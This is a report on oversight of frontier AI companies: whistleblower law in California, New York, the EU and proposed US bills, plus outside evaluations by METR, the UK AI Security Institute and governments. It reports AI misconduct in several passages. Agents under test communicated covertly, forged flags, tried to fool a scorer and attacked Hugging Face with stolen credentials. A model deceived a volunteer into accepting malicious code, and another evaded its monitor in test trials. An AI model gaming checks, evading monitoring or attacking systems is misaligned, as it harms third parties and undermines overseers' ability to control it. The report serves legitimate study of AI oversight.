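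Larger surveys have covered AI researchers in general. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. About 17% of those invited responded (738 people), and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed concerns from nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

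In an autumn 2019 survey, machine-learning researchers also predicted what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 3,030 researchers invited, 524 responded. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. But nearly everyone would recognise that imagined decision as important, while an unexplained fault twelve days before a launch is a less clear signal to act.

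### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Yoshua Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio helped found deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and many people on safety teams respect his judgement.

Employees who leave a company they think is moving too fast take their skill and reputation with them. They are also no longer tempted to stay quiet now to save their influence for the next model. Former employees can publish more freely, which was one of Brundage's reasons for leaving. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson came to think that pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies.

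The main argument for staying is that somebody has to see the fault. Suppose four members of a monitoring team would each independently have a 50% chance of reporting a serious problem, and the other members never would. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 94%. If three of the four leave and their replacements stay silent, that chance falls to 50%. Outside evaluators and regulators would also lose a source of information.

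Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, chose to stay when Leike and Sutskever resigned in 2024. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he planned to spend his last months there doing his best for safety, for example by getting watermarking deployed. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-written. That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that a watermarking tool had been ready for about a year, and that OpenAI had held it back partly because it feared losing users. OpenAI said it was weighing risks such as easy evasion and unfair effects on non-native English speakers. Aaronson had helped build the tool, but other people decided whether to release it.

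Resignations also have a mixed record. Leike's did not save his team. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers helped change the company's terms within weeks, but in that case journalists had the documents and could check them. Outsiders can check much less when someone resigns over a company's culture.

Whether to stay or leave therefore depends heavily on the job. Someone who can delay a release, or who is one of the few people reading the monitoring logs, gives up a lot by leaving, while someone whose safety work mainly makes a product easier to sell may give up little. Those who stay can guard against endlessly waiting for a better moment by writing down in advance what would make them speak up or resign, and giving a copy to a friend who will hold them to it.

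## What protection does an AI worker who gives a warning have?

The United States has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has written separate protections for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. Most states protect only workers who report lawbreaking, and the engineer whose monitoring software missed a model's escape in nine of fifty trials has found a danger but probably not a violation of the law. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it protects only government employees.

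Once an AI company is listed on a stock market, the older laws cover some safety concerns. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, an employee who reasonably believes that the company misled shareholders about its safety work can report that as possible fraud. Employees cannot use this route to report a danger that they think the company described honestly but was wrong to accept.

Whether a warning counts as a protected disclosure depends on who gives it, what it concerns and who receives it. If it qualifies, the worker's prospects depend on what a court can order and which side has the burden of proof. Narrow definitions can defeat a claim before anyone considers the danger the worker reported. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases,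 many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer testing the monitoring software fits that description, but a product engineer who comes across the same nine misses may not, and a contractor does not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

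A protected employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The engineer's model got past its monitor, but the engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that this could contribute to harm on that scale, which is seldom clear from a test log.

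The engineer has an easier route, because SB 53 also protects reports that the company has violated the Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A report that the company broke its own framework needs no estimate of casualties. It therefore avoids the limit that Sayidali and colleagues criticise, which is that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. If the company committed in its framework to a monitor that misses no more than 5% of escapes, the engineer can report a higher miss rate as a violation. If it committed only to "appropriate monitoring", the engineer would find it much harder to show a violation. A company can therefore narrow its workers' protection by writing vaguer commitments.

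California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, covers other employees who report suspected violations. So it would also protect the product engineer for reporting a breach of the framework, but not for reporting a danger that involves no violation.

To be protected, the warning must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under the same Act.

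An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. The court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation if it finds reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. When deciding this, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order.

SB 53 also divides the burden of proof in the worker's favour. The worker must show that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

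The burden of proof matters when a company has more than one motive for a dismissal. Suppose the company dismisses the engineer three weeks after the report and cites an old breach of its data rules. A judge concludes that the report contributed to the decision, but that there is a 60% chance the company would have dismissed the engineer for the breach alone. If the law required the engineer to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, the engineer would lose. Under SB 53 the engineer wins, because the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, and 60% is too low. (Courts set no exact figure, but lawyers often describe the standard as about 75%.) The rule could decide a dispute like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner describes, in which he says OpenAI used a real but minor breach to punish him for a security memo.

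The Act forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company violates this ban as soon as it makes such a contract, even if no employee ever tries to disclose anything. The Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures such as violating the framework or hiding an incident, but not to violations of the whistleblower section, so enforcement of the ban depends largely on workers who are willing to sue.

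Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company has to update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it. This improves on a system in which a manager can stop a warning from reaching the board. But if a release is twelve days away, both the monthly update and the quarterly report could come after it. And if only one engineer has read the logs, the company may soon work out who gave the warning.

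*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. A developer must post a notice of those rights or send one to each covered employee every year. That should help staff who keep quiet because they don't know their rights.

### New York and the European Union

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The original bill included them, but legislators removed them by amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

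The omission matters less because New York's general labour law already protects private-sector workers who report dangers that break no law. Since an expansion signed in 2021, workers need only reasonably believe that a law has been broken or that a substantial danger exists, according to the business journal CNYBJ. The law covers independent contractors, and Safety+Health's *New York expands whistleblower protections for private-sector employees* reports that it also covers former employees. Workers can report to a supervisor or, normally after trying to tell the employer, to a public body. They can skip that first step if the danger is imminent. A court can order reinstatement and back pay. The worker's burden of proof is heavier than in California, because the employer does not have to produce clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in New York, but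 an engineer in San Francisco can't count on New York's law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more kinds of people than any of these laws: employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and people who help someone else report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or to a public authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025.

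Workers can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. Courts must be able to grant interim relief and compensation. The burden of proof favours workers more than it does in California. Once workers show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

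The directive still protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, but not reports of danger that involve no breach. The AI Act, however, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so some dangers that are lawful in the United States may be breaches in Europe. That duty may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. The directive also works through member states' national laws. Someone in San Francisco may be able to use the AI Office's tool, but a European court probably can't give them their job back.

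### The proposed federal laws

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would close the largest gap in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report a violation of federal law, a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, or a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced model. Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would probably have fit the last category.

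The bill would protect warnings given to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors and colleagues with authority to act. Workers would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it reached no final decision within 180 days, they could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation safety statute, which is similar to the burden of proof in California's law. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration.

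Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that workers would not have to prove lawbreaking. They might still have to show that the company's response to a danger was inadequate, because the bill defines a reportable danger as a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. Gitau and colleagues object that this phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and lets a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. If the engineer's manager opens a review of the nine misses and releases the model anyway, lawyers could argue for years about whether the review was appropriate. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem, but deleting the phrase would eliminate it.

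The bill is also unclear about how to treat equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. For example, an engineer with a $300,000 salary and $500,000 of shares vesting each year who wins a case two years after being dismissed has lost $600,000 in salary and $1 million in shares. If back pay means salary alone, doubling it gives $1.2 million, which is less than the $1.6 million lost. If it includes the shares, the engineer gets $3.2 million. A court might award the shares as ordinary damages instead, but there is little case law on this, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not wages.

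A contract can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know they are unenforceable. S.1792 would help a worker who speaks and then has such an agreement invoked against them, but it would not punish the company for writing one. In finance, the SEC can already punish companies for such agreements. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, whether or not anyone stays silent, and one case in its 2024 financial year ended in an $18 million penalty.

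S.1792 went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and 22 groups backed it in a letter (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

Also in June 2026, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a rival bill, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as raising leading state anti-retaliation laws to "nationwide standards". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies gaps in the draft compared with SB 53. The draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but not those who report dangers that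 break no law, which SB 53 covers. It also lacks the notice of rights and the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. A similar Illinois bill, SB 315, contained both when it was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

The draft would also suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws like SB 53 most. It is uncertain whether the suspension would cover SB 53's whistleblower section. The draft exempts laws of general application, but that section applies only to frontier developers. In the worst case, a California engineer would lose the right to report catastrophic danger and gain a right to report federal violations.

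Trahan moved part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Her revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but it is not law either.

### A contractor's warning to an evaluator

Suppose a frontier developer pays a self-employed contractor to test an unreleased model. The contractor finds that the model gives far better help with a dangerous pathogen than its predecessor. The company intends to keep using the model internally, which breaks no law and no promise in its framework. The contractor tells a researcher at an outside evaluator about the finding, and the company ends the contract.

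| Law or bill | Does it cover the contractor? | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Is the evaluator a protected recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
| New York, general labour law | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Only if it also breaches EU law | Not normally |
| S.1792, if enacted | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No |

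The contractor has no clear protection anywhere, because none of these laws protects a disclosure to an ordinary evaluator. If the contractor had written to a federal health agency instead, S.1792 would probably have protected them. New York's law would probably have done so too, if they worked in the state and met its rule on telling the employer. SB 53 still would not have protected them. The contractor could argue that California should have classed them as an employee, but they would have to win that dispute before a court considered the warning.

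The researcher who hears the warning also risks retaliation. Gitau and colleagues point out that S.1792 would not protect an evaluator's staff from the developer, because the developer does not employ them. If the researcher tells a regulator, the developer can end the evaluator's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court extended protection in a similar way in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, when it held that Sarbanes-Oxley covers the staff of a listed company's contractors.

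The same gap is relevant to OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. Mikita Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Talking to METR or Redwood Research is not in itself a protected disclosure under SB 53, so a court could accept his account in full and still find that the law did not protect him. He would have a better claim if he could show that OpenAI dismissed him for something he had told his managers.

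Legislators have a reason to leave evaluators off the list. An evaluator is a private body that may work for several rival developers, and nobody elected or appointed it to keep secrets. A developer could solve much of the problem by contractually naming an evaluator as one of its official channels and promising not to punish anyone who uses it. The EU directive already lets a company have an outside party run its internal channel.

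### What the companies promise

Company policies are in some ways broader than these laws. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns in good faith, and the risk they report need not reach 50 casualties. Anthropic's anonymous channel takes reports that the company has broken its own safety rules, so it is closer to SB 53's protection for reports of violations. Google DeepMind's staff can use the general reporting channels in Google's code of conduct, which Google did not write with catastrophic AI risks in mind.

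These promises may be hard for a worker to enforce, because American courts don't always treat a staff policy as a contract. A company can also change its policy without asking anyone. For covered employees, SB 53 makes some of these promises legally binding, including an anonymous channel and regular updates.

Independent graders of these channels have mostly assessed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI campaigns for the others to publish theirs. Publishing a policy lets staff and lawyers find gaps before they need to use it, but even a perfect policy is weak evidence of how the company treats the people who use it. To judge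 that, a grader would need to know how many concerns were raised, how long each took to resolve, how many changed a decision, and where the people who raised them were working a year later.

### Paying people to report

Anti-retaliation law tries to return workers to where they would have been had they stayed silent. Two American programmes go further and pay whistleblowers. Under the SEC's programme, an employee or outsider whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30% of the money collected. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it. That person usually receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the Department of Justice joins the case and 25 to 30% if it does not.

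Awards could attract greedy or careless accusations as well as good ones. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by comparing similar False Claims Act cases under court rulings that made the financial incentives stronger or weaker. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

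This is better evidence than Dyck, Morse and Zingales's comparison of healthcare with other industries, because healthcare differs from those industries in many ways besides whistleblower awards. But both studies concern fraud, which leaves invoices and a sum of money for the government to recover. A settlement is also an imperfect sign that a case was strong, because companies sometimes pay to end a weak one.

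The engineer would earn nothing under either programme for reporting the nine misses in fifty unless they were part of a fraud. They could be part of one if the company told investors that the monitor worked, or used false test results to sell the model to a federal agency.

Adding whistleblower awards to the AI laws would not help much at current penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, while an engineer halfway through vesting a $2 million grant has $1 million in unvested shares to lose. Gitau and colleagues want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could then be fined up to $50 million, and a 10% award would be worth up to $5 million. Awards that large would give staff a reason to report, but they could also tempt someone to let a fault grow into a violation before reporting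 it.

### Slow courts, leaked secrets and false alarms

A worker with a strong legal claim may still win too late to save their career. Under S.1792, they could wait six months for the Department of Labor before going to court, and then perhaps years for a verdict. An AI safety researcher who returns after two years can be compensated for lost salary but not for lost experience, and will find different models, a different team and probably a manager who remembers the lawsuit.

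Workers on visas have even less time. Those with the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That deadline falls four months before S.1792 would let them sue in federal court. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending, as well as early court orders like those in SB 53. These orders are the best available remedy for the delay, because they could keep a worker employed during the case. But a court can't make colleagues invite that worker to meetings, and the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared such exclusion at least as much as dismissal.

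Companies worry more about their secrets, which current law protects by limiting who may hear a warning. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Here too, someone who reveals a secret to report a lawful danger is not covered.

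Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosure to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger were imminent and serious. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for this. The EU has a similar rule, but a mistake about a model's design can do harm that no later judgment can undo. A safer first step would be a government office with enough technical staff to judge a warning within days, since a worker who gets a prompt and competent answer has less reason to call a journalist.

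Such an office would also have to handle false alarms. Every law discussed here protects people who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. That protection is necessary because the engineer can't know before an investigation whether the nine misses came from the monitor or the test. None of these laws requires a company to stop a release because someone has reported a concern, so the main burden of a mistaken report is the time spent checking it.

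As an invented example, suppose stronger protection raises the number of reports an office receives from 20 to 100 a year, and the number of serious ones from 4 to 10. The office learns of six more dangers, even though the share of reports that are serious falls from 20% to 10%. If each report takes an expert three days to assess, the extra 80 reports take 240 working days, or about one expert's year. That work is worthwhile if even one of the six dangers could have killed dozens of people. But if the office has only one expert, the queue will grow and a serious report may wait behind dozens of weak ones.

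The real figures on warnings from AI workers are unknown, but some should appear soon. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about warnings from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

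## What can outside bodies see and do, and what follows from relying on them?

Whistleblower law can protect an engineer who tells an official that a monitor missed nine times in fifty trials. To find out whether the monitor is faulty, the official needs the trial logs and someone who can interpret them. If it is faulty, the official also needs a way to get it repaired before the release.

An outside body can oversee an AI company best if it can enter the company, see internal evidence, publish its findings without the company's approval, and stop a release. No outside body clearly has all four powers over a frontier developer.

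| Outside body | Enter | See internal evidence | Publish without approval | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | By invitation | Yes, within an agreed scope | Conclusions, under its 2026 terms, but not confidential evidence | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Tests models, some with safeguards off | Publishes results, on terms that are not public | No |
| US pre-release testing | Not known | Models, up to 30 days before release | Not known | Not through the framework, but export controls have had that effect |
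| European AI Office | No clear right to inspect offices | Can demand documents and access to models | Yes, if it protects trade secrets | Yes, within the EU |

### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest public account of an outside investigation at an AI company is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI asked for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and they spent six days there in all.

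The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym tasks had contributed to the behaviour.

The day before they reached this agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The agreed scope left out three topics from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but much less about why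 OpenAI failed to stop them.

Within those limits, their access was good. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the unreleased model mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

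METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to forge the "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a successful hack. They expected the automated scorer to check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched that check on. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

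METR describes a weakness in these findings at length. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and one did not say explicitly that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

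OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals disclosed in the text. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish thirty and paraphrase others. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

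In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Even without any threat from OpenAI, an evaluator who needs to be invited back has some reason to be tactful in the report.

### What a company can remove

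METR had accepted tighter terms for an earlier review, published in October 2025. OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to help with biological or cyber attacks. METR examined the test methods under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review's text. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a comparison between the published research paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

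The scope was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight. All six that METR considered urgent led to at least some change. For example, after METR asked for further checks on a biology test, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of the test because the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

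OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. The company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not share them, so METR could help improve the test without knowing which results would lead to a "High" rating.

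The terms loosened in early 2026, when METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

METR's longest stay at a company was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI caused most of the acceleration.

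Under the arrangement, Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it could require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the power to redact matters. Its conclusion remained, but Anthropic had removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

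The evidence available to the public supports a wide range of answers. Scores on Anthropic's main index of model capability had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers have to trust METR's judgement in settling on about two, because the missing evidence includes the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on it more than would be ideal.

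Anthropic also narrowed the work while it was under way. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Knowing the split would have been useful, since OpenAI's superalignment team received far less computing power than the company had promised.

METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence, so other people knew to ask for it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined because the material was commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that secrecy from competitors "does not preclude" showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.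 For now, METR, a private organisation that Anthropic invited in, has seen evidence that Byrne's elected committee has not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The withdrawn check supports his point about authority, because a bank can't send its supervisor away for asking about the wrong subject. But he goes too far if he means that METR can only say what Anthropic wants to hear. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

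### What governments can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers and can get versions that customers never see. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its best-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The models ran with their safeguards off, against no active defenders, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's rating of the models' cyber capability as "Critical". This gives the public a second opinion on the danger, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the models.

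Testing can also cause incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities during one of the institute's tests to pressure a real volunteer into accepting malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. An outside tester evidently needs the same containment it would expect of the company.

The United States government can act more forcefully, but outsiders know less about how it decides. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's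 request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests a model has to pass, or what officials do when company staff disagree with the result. An engineer who wanted to tell the testers about a faulty monitor would find no public description of what they examine.

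The European AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate models, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It has been able to enforce these rules against general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has little record to judge.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain evidence. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and sworn testimony about those safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess. But a lawsuit usually begins after the damage is done, and it can take years.

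### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

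On 3 December, the White House added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards. During that time they can learn how a company works, but they will have no minimum standards to check it against.

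How useful the audits are will depend on what the standards require. Suppose the standard requires a company to have a procedure for testing its monitoring software and to have a manager sign off each test. The company in the engineer's example could pass, because it has a procedure and somebody signed. An auditor would find the nine misses only if the standard required them to open the raw trial logs or ask the engineer.

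Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection applies less to simple facts that an auditor could check now, such as whether a company reran a failed test or whether anyone read a monitor's alerts.

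Three proposals in Congress would add powers that the Accord lacks. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so their access would not depend on an invitation, as METR's does. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

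None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long delay given the pace of development. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network.

### How overseers depend on a company's staff

The Hugging Face investigation is direct evidence that outsiders need insiders to tell them where to look. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After their second report noted the gap in this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, whether an agent had used the message board. The investigators could then check how complete the data were by picking 100 messages at random and looking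 for the agents that had written them. They say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

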